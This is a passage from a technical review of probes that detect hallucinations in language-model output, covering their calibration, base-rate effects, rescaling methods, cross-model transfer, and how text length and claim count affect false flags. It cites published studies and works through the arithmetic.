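The figure also reflects both how well the probe ranks claims and what share of them are true. Han and colleagues conclude that the 3-billion-parameter model's probe is less well calibrated because it beats random guessing only after more than 70% of claims are removed. If random guessing means 50% accuracy, much of this delay arises because only 34% of that model's claims were true. At the AUC of 0.726 that they report for this model, and assuming the scores of true and false claims each follow a bell curve, accuracy would reach 50% only after about 55% of the claims had been removed.

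*Grounding Probes* measures the calibration of probes that score a whole response for whether the supplied documents support it. This is a different task from checking facts about the world. On the RAGTruth test set, where 34.9% of responses are hallucinated, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.073 and 0.088. On individual tasks, where hallucination rates range from 18% to 64%, it was as high as 0.121.

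Even the lower figures may contain a base-rate error. The paper fitted its probes with balanced class weights, which make the two classes count equally in training and so have much the same effect as a 50% base rate. If each class's scores follow a bell curve and the AUC is 0.89, a probe calibrated at a 50% base rate would have an ECE of about 0.08 at a base rate of 34.9%. That is in the middle of the measured range, so changing the constant b might remove most of the error.

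The paper also reported results for each of the six models that wrote the responses, two of which hallucinated in only about 10% of their responses. The most accurate probe's F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.76 on the whole test set and about 0.40 on those two models' responses. A change in base rate alone can produce a drop of this size. For example, a probe that catches 80% of hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 20% of the others would have an F1 of 0.74 at a base rate of 34.9% and 0.44 at 10%, because most of its flags would then be false alarms.

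An experiment that Obeso and colleagues ran for another purpose gives some indirect evidence about calibration. They used their probes with adapters to block a model's answer to a question from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, whenever any token scored above 0.5. If the scores were calibrated, more than half of the answers that got through should have been right.

| Model | Answers right without the probe | Answers right after filtering at 0.5 |
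|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.1% | 23.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.5% | 11.3% |

Only the largest model passes, and it does so narrowly. For Qwen, 89% of the answers that the probe scored below 0.5 were wrong, so those scores greatly understated the risk. The base rate is a likely cause, since 94.5% of all Qwen's answers were wrong. At that rate, a score of 0.5 from a probe trained on balanced data should become 0.945. These probes were trained mostly or entirely on long texts, so the exact correction would differ. In an accurate biography, the scores should instead overstate the risk.

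### Rescaling scores with a labelled sample

With some labelled claims from the new kind of text, one can fit the correction instead of assuming it. Two standard methods work on the total z = ln(p/(1 − p)), the number that σ turns into the score. Temperature scaling divides it by a constant T:

p′ = σ(z/T)

Platt scaling multiplies it by one constant and adds another:

p′ = σ(az + c)

T, or a and c, are fitted to the labelled sample, usually by minimising the same penalty used to train a linear probe. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which helps when a probe is too confident in both directions. But it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct for a change in the base rate. Platt scaling can correct for both overconfidence and a changed base rate. In the example where AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.75 and the base rate from 50% to 20%, it would need a = 0.48 and c = −1.39.

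Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, tested both methods on six models, using TriviaQA and TruthfulQA but no probes. Their baselines rescaled the token probabilities of whole answers. Their own method split answers into claims, rated each claim by its token probabilities or by the confidence expressed in a model's statements about it, and rescaled those ratings. For some models, they also counted how often a claim recurred across several sampled answers.

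On TriviaQA, Platt scaling of whole-answer scores lowered ECE from 0.046 to 0.013 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.044 to 0.010 for Mistral 7B, but the rescaled scores are almost useless for finding errors. Their Brier scores, the average squared gap between a score and the outcome (0 or 1), were 0.249 and 0.250. Giving every answer a score of 0.5 also produces 0.25. Because the signals were weak, Platt scaling had probably given every answer nearly the same score. This lowers ECE without helping anyone choose what to check.

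Rescaling can also make calibration worse. On TriviaQA, Platt scaling raised ECE from 0.101 to 0.232 for GPT-4 and from 0.090 to 0.232 for GPT-4o. The claim-level method did far better for GPT-4o on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.006, but its ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.412. Abbasli and colleagues attribute the TruthfulQA result to questions with false premises, which led the model to make wrong claims confidently. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 0.2% average error rate among the answers their method retained on TruthfulQA, which implies that nearly all of those answers counted as correct.

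There is less evidence for detectors that read activations. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) lowered the ECE of one such detector from 0.142 to 0.031 by fitting the calibration on a validation split and testing it on separate but similar data, which is the favourable case. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a method that adjusted token probabilities was well calibrated on its own dataset but did worse than unadjusted token probabilities on other mathematics datasets. Calibrating a trivia probe on more trivia is therefore unlikely to make its scores reliable probabilities for claims in long texts.

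Rescaling the scores with a small labelled sample of long texts should correct for a wrong base rate and general overconfidence. Rescaling can't improve the ranking, because both methods keep items in the same order as long as a is positive. Wrong labels in the sample also carry over into the rescaled scores.

A single pair of constants also cannot fix calibration errors that differ between groups of claims. Suppose that half the items scored 0.4 are dates, of which 20% are false, and the other half are citations, of which 60% are false. The score is calibrated for the whole set, but too high for the dates and too low for the citations. The same problem arises if the error rate differs between the beginning and end of a response.

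A few hundred labelled entities can be used to correct a large calibration error, but they are too few to confirm that the remaining error is small. If 200 entities are labelled and 20% are false, the estimated base rate has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which limits how precise the correction can be. The margin is wider if many of the entities come from the same few responses. If the 200 entities are split into ten bins of 20, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of around 0.06 by chance.

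### Why probability of error differs from belief

A calibrated score describes how often similar items are false, but not how the model treats any one of them. We could say that a model believes a claim if it repeats the claim when sampled again, affirms it when asked, and relies on it in later reasoning. A model that has learned a popular misconception may meet all three conditions for a false claim.

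A probe trained on labels could give a misconception a high score even if the model is sure of it, because claims on that subject were often false in the training data. Similarly, an editor who knows that a writer gets a third of all dates wrong might put the chance of error at one third for a date the writer is sure of. The editor's estimate can be well calibrated without reflecting the writer's confidence.

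### Probes that read another model's text

If a probe measured the writing model's own uncertainty, it should work much better on that model's text than on other models' text. Obeso and colleagues tested this by taking probes with adapters for five models and applying each one to text from all five. AUC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on the model's own. Changing the source of the training text also made little difference. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B trained on text by Llama-3.1-8B had AUCs within 0.02 of those for one trained on Mistral's own text.

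A probe can work on a much smaller model than the one that generated the text. In tests by Han and colleagues, a probe on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUC of 0.726 on that model's own claims and 0.700 on claims by the 405-billion-parameter model. Results for closed models were more mixed. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.73 on claims by InstructGPT, 0.70 on ChatGPT and 0.63 on Perplexity. Perplexity's answers are based on web searches, so they may contain more facts that the probed model never learned. Probes on Gemma-2-9B did worse, with AUCs from 0.55 to 0.61.

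Gupta and Buscaldi found that the hidden states of a model that only read a text could match or beat those of the model that wrote it for locating the start of a hallucination, sometimes even when the reading model was smaller. *Grounding Probes* always uses a model that did not write the response. Removing one writing model's responses from its training data changed AUC by at most about 0.02. This last result is weak evidence about knowledge or belief, because the reading model is given the documents needed to judge each response.

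Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes mostly detect signs of falsehood common to all models. These might include an obscure subject, a suspiciously exact number, or the typical form of an invented citation. On this view, the score reflects how suspicious a claim looks more than whether the model that wrote it believes it.

But models trained on much the same text also learn many of the same facts. The reading model may therefore be checking each claim against what it learned in training, which may be a good stand-in for what the writing model learned. Two patterns in the results of Obeso and colleagues fit this explanation. Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, and all the probes did better on text by smaller models. A large model has probably learned many facts that a small one gets wrong, while a small model hasn't learned some of the true facts in a large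 one's text. The first pattern is weaker evidence, since the larger models also had larger adapters.

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* offers another hint that probes use more than style. Its tests included swapping one entity for another, which keeps a sentence's grammar but changes whether it is true. AUC fell by at most 2.4 percentage points in these and several other tests, while a detector that responded only to style should have done much worse.

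To examine shared knowledge more directly, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) trained linear probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. One probe used the answering model's hidden states, and the others used the hidden states of different models reading the same question. For factual questions, the probe on the answering model had no real advantage over the others for two of the three main models.

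The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe reading one model's hidden states could also predict whether another model was right. The researchers then tested the probes, without retraining them, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the answering model's own hidden states gave better predictions than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. This advantage appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the layers and grew with depth. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

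This is evidence that hidden states contain some information specific to the model, but the effect is small. In a follow-up that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the gain in AUC on TriviaQA, averaged over layers, was 0.015 to 0.034. Even with that gain, AUC on these disputed questions was only about 0.49 to 0.57, so most of what the probes used was common to the models.

The experiment can't show whether the common part is knowledge of the answer or a sense that the question is obscure. Ashuach and colleagues found that much of their probes' accuracy on factual questions came from the names and nouns in the question, which is consistent with both explanations. Their probes also read the hidden state before the model answered, so they can't show what the model believed about a particular claim.

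One could separate the explanations with pairs of statements that differ only in a fact, such as "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911" and "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1912". General signs of falsehood would be almost the same in both. If the false statement scored higher only when the model reading it knew the right year, the score would depend on that model's knowledge. One could then test for belief by training the model to accept 1912. A probe that tracked belief should start giving the 1912 statement the lower score, even though it is still false.

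### Asking the model directly

Another approach is to ask the model whether it has made an error. Obeso and colleagues chose a sentence from a response and asked the model that wrote it a yes-or-no question: did the sentence contain a hallucination? They kept only sentences whose labelled entities were all correct or all hallucinated, and balanced the two groups. The model could see the whole conversation.

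AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long texts. The 70-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion-parameter one. Training the models with adapters to answer this question helped only slightly, so a badly worded prompt probably isn't the main reason for the poor results. The researchers concluded that internal representations are better suited to long texts.

*Grounding Probes* found a similar gap on RAGTruth. Its probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89, while the verdicts of the same four models, when prompted, had AUCs of 0.42 to 0.73. Better prompting would probably narrow the gap, because the paper used one untuned prompt and the lowest AUC, for Llama-3.1-8B, is below chance.

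The results don't establish that the model knows it is wrong but won't admit it. A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples which patterns go with errors, and some of those patterns may play no part in how the model judges a claim. For instance, a hidden state could encode that a subject is rare without the model treating its statement as doubtful. The model's verdict may also be a poor measure of its belief, since a model might defend a sentence only because it has already written it.

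Changing the hidden states and checking how the model's writing changes is a better test of whether it uses the information in them. Han and colleagues picked out neurons with large weights in their probes and fixed each one at an extreme value in the direction associated with true claims. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of supported facts in biographies rose from 0.60 to 0.66. On LongFact, where the measure also penalises leaving facts out, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.62. The neurons therefore seem to affect what the model writes, but each test covered only ten subjects. Part of the gain on biographies could also come from the model making fewer or safer claims, which would make the text more accurate without showing that the probe's score measures belief.

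## How do the scores change as the text grows longer and holds more claims?

The date "1921" in the Curie biography comes after seven other items, one of them wrong. As a text grows longer, its later items are farther from the start and follow more errors, and the whole text contains more claims. Distance and earlier errors can change how accurate the model is and what its hidden states contain. More claims also mean more false alarms, even if every score keeps the same meaning.

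Most of the evidence on how position in the text and earlier errors affect scores comes from token probabilities, not probes. The effects of the number of claims follow from arithmetic.

### Accuracy and calibration over a long output

The most detailed measurements come from SALT, the benchmark whose correct outputs a program can compute. Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models on it and found that the models were more accurate early in an output than later on.

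The researchers also measured how calibration changed with position in the output. Their basic confidence score for a unit, such as one number in a matrix, was the average probability the model gave to the unit's tokens. The ECE of these raw scores rose steadily from about 0.2 near the start of an output to more than 0.5 near the end.

The probabilities likely stay high while accuracy falls. If the average score stayed at 0.95, for example, accuracy would have to drop from 75% to 45% to raise ECE from 0.2 to 0.5. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in text that models write while reasoning. Its uncertainty measure, also based on token probabilities, fell in later segments, even though a model can continue from an early mistake with high confidence. A long text makes the next words easier to predict whether or not the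 text is true.

Amit and colleagues removed much of this error with binned recalibration. This method sorts scores into bins of equal width and replaces each score with the share of units in its bin that were correct in a separate labelled sample. The ECE of the recalibrated scores was high at the start of an output but soon dropped, and it stayed well below that of the raw scores for most of the text.

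The high calibration error at the start makes sense because the bins don't take position into account. Suppose 90% of units are right in the first tenth of an output and 40% in the rest, and the raw scores barely differ between right and wrong units. Overall accuracy is then 45%, so recalibration gives nearly every unit a score of about 0.45. That score is off by 0.45 in the first tenth and by only 0.05 afterwards. A text can therefore have a low ECE overall but a large error in one part.

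Binned recalibration also made the ranking worse, because it gives every unit in a bin the same score and discards any useful order among them. The other two methods that Amit and colleagues tried don't use labels. They largely preserve the order, but their ECE stayed higher through most of the output. The comparison didn't include Platt scaling, which uses labels and keeps the order.

SALT tests token probabilities and stated confidence on artificial tasks, not probes on factual prose, so we can't use its figures to estimate how far a probe's scores drift over a biography.

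### Separating earlier errors from length

A late item could be wrong because the text before it contains errors or because that text is long. In SALT, when 15% of the earlier units were wrong, the next unit was right only about half the time. But a hard problem can cause errors both early and late in an output, so this doesn't prove that early errors cause later ones.

Amit and colleagues tested the cause directly on one task, in which the model replaces each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). Each correct answer depends only on the input, so changing an earlier answer doesn't change what the right answer is later. The experiment went like this:

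1. Take an output that the model has already written and choose a target position.
2. Corrupt some correct answers before the target, or repair some wrong ones.
3. Have the model write the target answer again after the altered text.
4. Compare the result with what the model writes there after its original text.

Corrupting earlier answers lowered the chance that the target answer was correct by 23 percentage points on average, and repairing them raised it by 12. Each comparison uses the same model, problem and position, so differences in difficulty can't explain these changes. Older errors mattered as well as recent ones. The share of correct answers in the whole earlier text had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten answers when the analysis included both. The model may be using its earlier answers as examples of the rule to follow.

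The effect of length is less certain because the researchers estimated it statistically instead of varying length in the experiment. With the correctness of earlier answers held constant, the chance of a correct answer fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest texts to the longest. About 95% of that fall came within the first 67 answers (95% confidence interval 54 to 72).

The length effect is considerable, though Amit and colleagues call it "bounded". When every earlier answer was right, their model predicted a 92% chance of a correct answer at the start and at most 23% in the longest texts. The decline may level off partly because accuracy has little further to fall. The decline with length was 50 points before adjusting for earlier errors and 43 points after, so most of it remained. The experiment shows that errors cause further errors, but not that they explain most of the loss in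 long outputs.

The DNA task may also exaggerate the effect of length. Unlike writing a biography, it requires the model to keep its place in a long, repetitive sequence. If the model loses its place, most of the answers that follow will be wrong.

### Accuracy in long factual texts

In factual prose, accuracy falls much less. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words (*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*). The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% in the shortest biographies to 90.5% in the longest. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

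These averages understate the change within a text. If the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography, and facts are spread evenly, the error rate is 5.5% in the first 100 words and 10.5% in the other 400.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the fall. To test whether early errors cause later ones, they changed a detail in a biography's first sentence, such as the date of birth, and let the model continue. Accuracy in the first sentence dropped from 97.1% to 83.0%, but accuracy in the rest of the text barely changed, from 90.8% to 91.2%. In ordinary biographies, a fact was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong (a correlation of about 0.1). They found no significant correlation between errors further apart.

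In a test of the effect of length, the model wrote about a person's early life and then wrote 200 words about the person's career. The career section was about 92.5% accurate whether the early-life section was 100 or 400 words long.

The third explanation is that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. The researchers compared 400-word texts on one topic with texts that gave 200 words to each of two topics. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher in the two-topic texts. GPT-4o seems to use its most reliable facts first and less reliable ones when it has to keep writing on the same topic.

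These results don't contradict SALT, because one false detail is a much milder change than many corrupted answers. A wrong birthday is unlikely to make the model get a later job title wrong. The study covers only one model, and its automatic checker agreed with people on 89% of facts. Later facts are probably more obscure and harder to confirm, so checker mistakes could explain part of the fall.

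Image captions show a steeper rise in errors. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) examined 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes pictures. The model hallucinated 4.1% of the objects it mentioned in the first claim of a caption and 17.9% of those in the fourth or later claims. Earlier research suggests that such models rely less on the image as they write, which cannot happen when a model recalls facts from memory without an image.

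If Zhao and colleagues are right, late errors in prose mostly involve facts that the model has learned poorly. A probe trained on trivia should have learned to detect this kind of weakness. But the model may get many of these facts right on some attempts, and the TriviaQA filter removes such borderline cases from training. The probe may therefore have had the fewest training examples of the facts that cause the most errors late in a text.

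As the error rate rises, the same score also indicates a higher chance that a claim is false. Suppose a score of 0.30 is calibrated for the first 100 words of a text, where 5.5% of facts are false. If 10.5% of facts are false in the rest of the text and nothing else changes, correcting for the higher error rate raises that score to 0.46.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how a hallucination probe's calibration changes with token position. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) tested probes and other detectors on claims from several sources, including long texts, and found that detectors using internal representations often did better than those using token probabilities. But they scored each claim without its surrounding text, so its original position couldn't affect its hidden states. When a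 probe scores tokens in the original text, all the preceding text could affect the scores.

One could measure how earlier text affects the probe's scores by comparing its scores on the same factual passage at the start of a text and after 500 words on another subject. Adding errors to those 500 words, while leaving the passage unchanged, would show the separate effect of earlier mistakes.

### Probes trained on short inputs and tested on long ones

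In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger change in length, but with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes without any very long prompts. The long test prompts were mainly computer code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the harmful ones had an attack request inserted somewhere in the code.

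The probe gives each prompt one score, so it has to combine information from all the prompt's tokens. The method of combining this information made a large difference.

| Method | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
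| Maximum of rolling averages | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Learned weighted average, long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

A plain average dilutes the signal. A harmful request of 500 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt makes up less than 0.1% of the tokens averaged. Taking the maximum avoids dilution, but one misleading token anywhere in the prompt can cause a false alarm. The maximum in the table adds up the highest values from 20 sets of weights. A maximum doesn't always fail this badly, since another version of the same design had a false alarm rate of 7.8% on long prompts.

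The most successful compromise takes a weighted average over each run of 10 tokens and then picks the highest average:

score = max over t of (Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j)

Both sums cover the 10 tokens ending at position t, v_j is the value the probe gives token j, and α_j is a learned weight. A short harmful passage can still produce a high score, but a single stray token usually has less influence because its neighbours count too. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

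The hidden states therefore still contained a usable signal in very long inputs, and the main problem was how the probe combined it. This gives some support for training hallucination probes on short answers. The support is limited because a harmful request stays much the same when it is placed inside a mass of code, while a trivia answer differs from a fact in a biography in several ways besides length.

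A hallucination probe that scores one entity also combines only a few tokens, however long the response is, so its score isn't diluted in the same way. Dilution becomes a problem again when someone wants a single score for the whole response.

### Why a maximum rises with length

The span-max rule makes long spans more likely to be flagged, and this effect is much larger when the maximum is taken over a whole text. If each token independently has probability F(x) of scoring below x, the probability that the maximum of n tokens is below x is F(x)ⁿ.

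The table assumes that the probe's totals for correct tokens follow a bell curve and that a single correct token has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold.

| Tokens | Average maximum, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5% |
| 13 | 1.67 | 12% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | more than 99.9% |

If a short prompt has a 1.1% chance of a false alarm and token scores are independent, a prompt about 150 times as long has an 82% chance. This calculation ignores any link between neighbouring tokens' scores, but it gives a sense of what happened to the maximum score in the Gemini experiment.

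The problem is milder for entities because the span term in training penalises high scores in correct spans. But the probe uses the same weights for spans of every length, so it may overstate the risk for long correct spans and understate it for short ones, even if its average score is right.

Obeso and colleagues found that the annotator often marks a long phrase when it can't trace an error to one name or date. Long spans may therefore be false more often than short ones, which would justify some of their higher scores.

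Averaging token scores would remove most of the length effect but could hide the error. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied hallucinated spans in RAGTruth using token probabilities from four models. The best measures had an AUC close to 0.8 for the first token of a span, but AUC was only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. Once a model has written the first name of the wrong person, for example, the surname may be easy to predict. The median span was six to eight tokens, so an average would consist mostly of tokens that carry almost no signal.

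Snel and Oh didn't test probes, and a hidden state may reveal errors that token probabilities miss. The error also doesn't always come first, as "born in 2002" shows. Taking the maximum score works wherever the signal appears, which is a good reason to keep it and correct for length separately.

One possible correction extends Platt scaling with a term for the number of tokens:

p′ = σ(az + c + d ln n)

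Here z is the span's original total, n is its number of tokens, and the constants a, c and d come from labelled long texts. If long correct spans score too high, d will be negative. A similar term could correct for position in the text.

### More claims mean more false flags

Obeso and colleagues' best probes, which use adapters, catch about 70% of hallucinated entities in long texts while wrongly flagging 10% of correct ones. The table shows what those rates would mean on average for a response with 40 entities.

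| False entities | False entities flagged | Correct entities flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged entities that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 64% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 27% | 1.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0% | 0% |

If 8 entities are false, most flags point to real errors. If only 2 are false, nearly three quarters of the flags are wrong, although the probe is just as good at telling true from false. For a base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is

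precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The number of entities doesn't appear in this formula. If a text doubles in length and its error rate stays the same, a reader gets twice as many flags, but the same share of them are right. Precision falls when errors become rarer, so the same probe is less useful on text from a more accurate model. At the error rates estimated above for GPT-4o's biographies, 29% of flags would be right in the first 100 words and 45% in the rest.

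A completely correct response is more likely to get a false flag if it contains more entities. If each entity has an independent 10% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9ⁿ for n entities, which is 65% for 10 entities and 98.5% for 40. A rule that blocked any response with a flagged entity would therefore block nearly every correct response with 40 entities.

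Raising the threshold reduces false flags but sharply lowers recall. Limiting the chance of any false flag to 10% in a correct response with 40 entities would require a false positive rate of about 0.26% per entity. At that rate, recall would fall from 70% to about 16% if the scores of true and false entities follow two bell curves of equal width.

Counting the flags doesn't help much either. If the flags are independent of each other, a correct response gets 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9, and a response with 2 false entities gets 5.2 on average. A reader who sees five flags therefore can't tell whether the response is correct or has 2 false entities.

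### When false flags come in clusters

False positives probably aren't independent of each other. A biography may mention the same obscure university five times, and a probe that wrongly flags it once will probably flag it again. An obscure subject could also raise the scores of every entity in a text.

Suppose the false positive rate is 2% in half of all responses and 18% in the other half. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one false flag in a correct response with 40 entities falls from 98.5% to 78%. In the most extreme case, every response has either no false flags or 40, and the chance is 10%.

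Clustering leaves the average number of false flags at 4, so precision over a large collection of texts doesn't change if the errors themselves occur as before. But the false flags would be concentrated in fewer texts, so some readers would see none while others would see many warnings on a correct text.

Zhao and colleagues measured a weak correlation between neighbouring errors, but this doesn't show how strongly a probe's false flags cluster within a text, because the errors they studied were the model's. They also compared each fact with the average for its own response, which removes differences between easy and hard subjects. Anyone with a probe's scores for many long texts could measure the clustering by counting the false flags in each one.

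### Ranking errors within one response

Obeso and colleagues report a pooled AUC for their probes, which compares hallucinated and correct entities from the whole test set. Their LongFact test uses 1,000 prompts, so if every response had the same mix of hallucinated and correct entities, only about one pair in 1,000 would come from the same response. The AUC would depend almost entirely on whether a hallucinated entity in one response scores higher than a correct entity in another, but a reader checking a single text needs to know which of its entities are most likely to be wrong.

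In a made-up example, half of the responses in a test answer easy prompts, and 10% of their entities are false. The other half answer hard prompts, and 50% of their entities are false. A probe gives every entity in an easy response a score of 0.1 and every entity in a hard response a score of 0.5. These scores separate the responses with fewer false entities from those with more, but they don't separate true entities from false ones within a response.

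These scores are perfectly calibrated. Their pooled AUC is 0.74, because most false entities come from hard responses and most true ones from easy responses. But all the scores within any one response are equal, so the AUC within each response is 0.5. A reader can therefore use the probe to decide which texts to distrust, but not which items in them to check.

SALT found this problem with token probabilities. Amit and colleagues calculated AUC separately within each output, and for many models the AUC for individual units was between 0.45 and 0.7. Some models therefore ranked their own correct and incorrect answers no better than chance. Pooled AUC was higher when the researchers scored whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, instead of single units. This might favour scoring claims over single entities, but pooled AUC doesn't show whether larger units are easier to rank within one text.

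Short answers provide similar evidence. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compared pooled AUC with AUC among different answers to the same question. On TruthfulQA, the second figure was noticeably lower for one detector, HARP. On TyDiQA-GP, the two figures were much closer for all three detectors tested. The size of the gap therefore has to be measured for each detector and dataset.

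Length can also raise pooled AUC. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that simple measures of length often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. A detector that scores a response by its highest token score will tend to give longer responses higher scores even when they contain no errors, so its pooled AUC could partly reflect length.

Snel and Oh also calculated AUC for each response. The average followed the pooled result, but AUC for the first hallucinated token varied widely between responses. Small numbers of false entities make this variation hard to interpret. For example, a response with 2 false entities and 38 true ones provides 76 pairs of one false and one true entity, and an unusual score for one false entity affects half of them.

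AUC within a response also requires at least one false entity and one true one, so it excludes responses without errors, where every flag is a false alarm. A test of a probe for long texts should therefore report the number of false flags per error-free response as well as AUC within responses.

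## Which kinds of error do the probes catch, and which do they miss?

A probe's AUC covers every kind of error in its test set, so a high figure can hide a kind that the probe hardly detects. A text about Marie Curie could contain all of these:

| Kind of error | Example | Present in trivia training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entity | The text cites a paper by Curie that doesn't exist | Rarely |
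| Wrong value | She won the chemistry prize in 1921 (it was 1911) | Yes |
| Relational error | Pierre Curie shared the chemistry prize (both are real, but he didn't) | Yes, if one name is the answer |
| Reasoning error | Her prizes, in 1903 and 1911, came six years apart | Rarely |
| Contradiction of a supplied document | The document says she moved to Paris in 1891, and the summary says 1892 | No |
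| Learned falsehood | She discovered radioactivity (Henri Becquerel did) | Some |

The last column is a judgment based on how TriviaQA works, not a count. A wrong trivia answer is usually a real name that doesn't fit the question. New Haven is a real city, and the error lies in its relation to Connecticut. The question already specifies that relation, so only the name is in doubt. Trivia answers seldom include references, so the model has few chances to invent one, and it has no source document to contradict. The data does include some learned falsehoods, because the TriviaQA filter keeps a question that the model got wrong five times, even if it gave the same wrong answer each time.

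The categories overlap because "learned falsehood" describes why a model makes an error, while the others describe what is wrong with the statement. For example, a model could have learned the date 1921 from an unreliable web page.

### Names, dates and numbers

Obeso and colleagues sorted the entities in Llama-3.1-8B's LongFact++ responses by type, using spaCy, a program that tags names, dates, numbers and similar items. Dates, people and organisations were the most common. AUC was broadly similar across the types with at least 200 examples, both for the linear probe and for the probe with adapters.

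Small differences could have gone unnoticed. If a quarter of 200 entities are hallucinated and the true AUC is 0.87, the 95% margin of error is about 0.07 either way. The tags also record the type of entity, not the type of error. An invented chemist and a real chemist credited with someone else's discovery are both tagged as people, so the result doesn't show whether the probe catches one of these errors more often.

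Equal AUCs for dates and names don't guarantee equal false alarm rates. The AUC for dates compares dates only with other dates, so it wouldn't change if every date scored higher than every name. A single threshold would then flag many correct dates and miss many wrong names. This could easily happen because error rates differ by type. In HalluEntity's biographies, 36% of numbers were hallucinated but only 13% of people's names, probably because the prompt had supplied the subject's name.

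Yeh and colleagues looked for such imbalances in uncertainty scores based on token probabilities. With Llama3-8B, the plain probability score had an AUC of only 0.57. At its best threshold, it caught 74% of hallucinated entities, but only 18% of the entities it flagged were hallucinated, compared with 15% of all entities in the dataset. The best method, Focus, had an AUC of 0.78, and 38% of the entities it flagged were hallucinated.

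Focus scores only keywords such as names and numbers. Part of its gain over the plain score comes from removing false alarms on words like "is" and "to", which are almost never wrong. Focus still gave high scores to correct names, including "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale". Many names can plausibly follow a phrase like "he starred in", so the model gives each a modest probability even when it has learned the right one.

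Errors also depended on a word's position in the sentence. The plain probability score raised most of its false alarms near the start and missed more hallucinations towards the end, where most hallucinations occur. Focus counters this by adding to each word's uncertainty score part of the scores of the earlier words it attends to. As a result, it missed fewer hallucinations near the end but also flagged more correct words there.

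Nobody appears to have published the same analysis for hallucination probes. They may do better, since they are trained on labels and can learn that a correct film title is often hard to predict. To find out, one could set a single threshold and report the false positive rate and recall for each type of entity and each part of the sentence.

### Relational errors

An annotator who marks entities has trouble when a sentence makes a false claim about real ones. Claude was told to extract "just the entity itself", but it often marked a longer phrase when no single name or date was at fault. Obeso and colleagues give as examples "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" and a phrase that begins "never ratified by the U.S. Senate" and gives Senator Henry Jackson's opposition as the reason. The academy and the senator exist, so any error is in what the phrases say about them.

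Many of the spans well above the median length of 5 tokens are such phrases, but they are a small minority of all spans. The paper prints 50 randomly chosen spans, and only four contain a verb form that states what someone or something did, which suggests a share between 2% and 19%. The list doesn't include labels, so some of those four statements may be true.

The published AUCs therefore depend mostly on short spans, and a probe could do badly on relational errors without lowering its AUC much. The test may also leave out many relational errors. In the audit with planted errors, all the errors Claude missed were in spans it never marked, and errors seem easiest to overlook when each name is correct on its own.

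It's hard to predict how well a probe scores the relational errors that Claude does mark. The hidden state at "1946" depends on the whole phrase, so it can in principle reflect a false relation. But the span-max rule tends to raise the scores of all long spans, true or false. In one annotated legal text, the probe responded to "at his residence in San Diego", an invented detail that isn't really an entity. This is somewhat encouraging, but it is only one example. A proper test could use the released annotations to compute AUC separately for phrases that state a relation and for plain names, dates and numbers.

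A probe trained only on trivia is also at a disadvantage because its training labels mark only the answer to each question. In "never ratified by the U.S. Senate", the doubtful part is a verb, and trivia answers are seldom verbs.

### Mathematical reasoning

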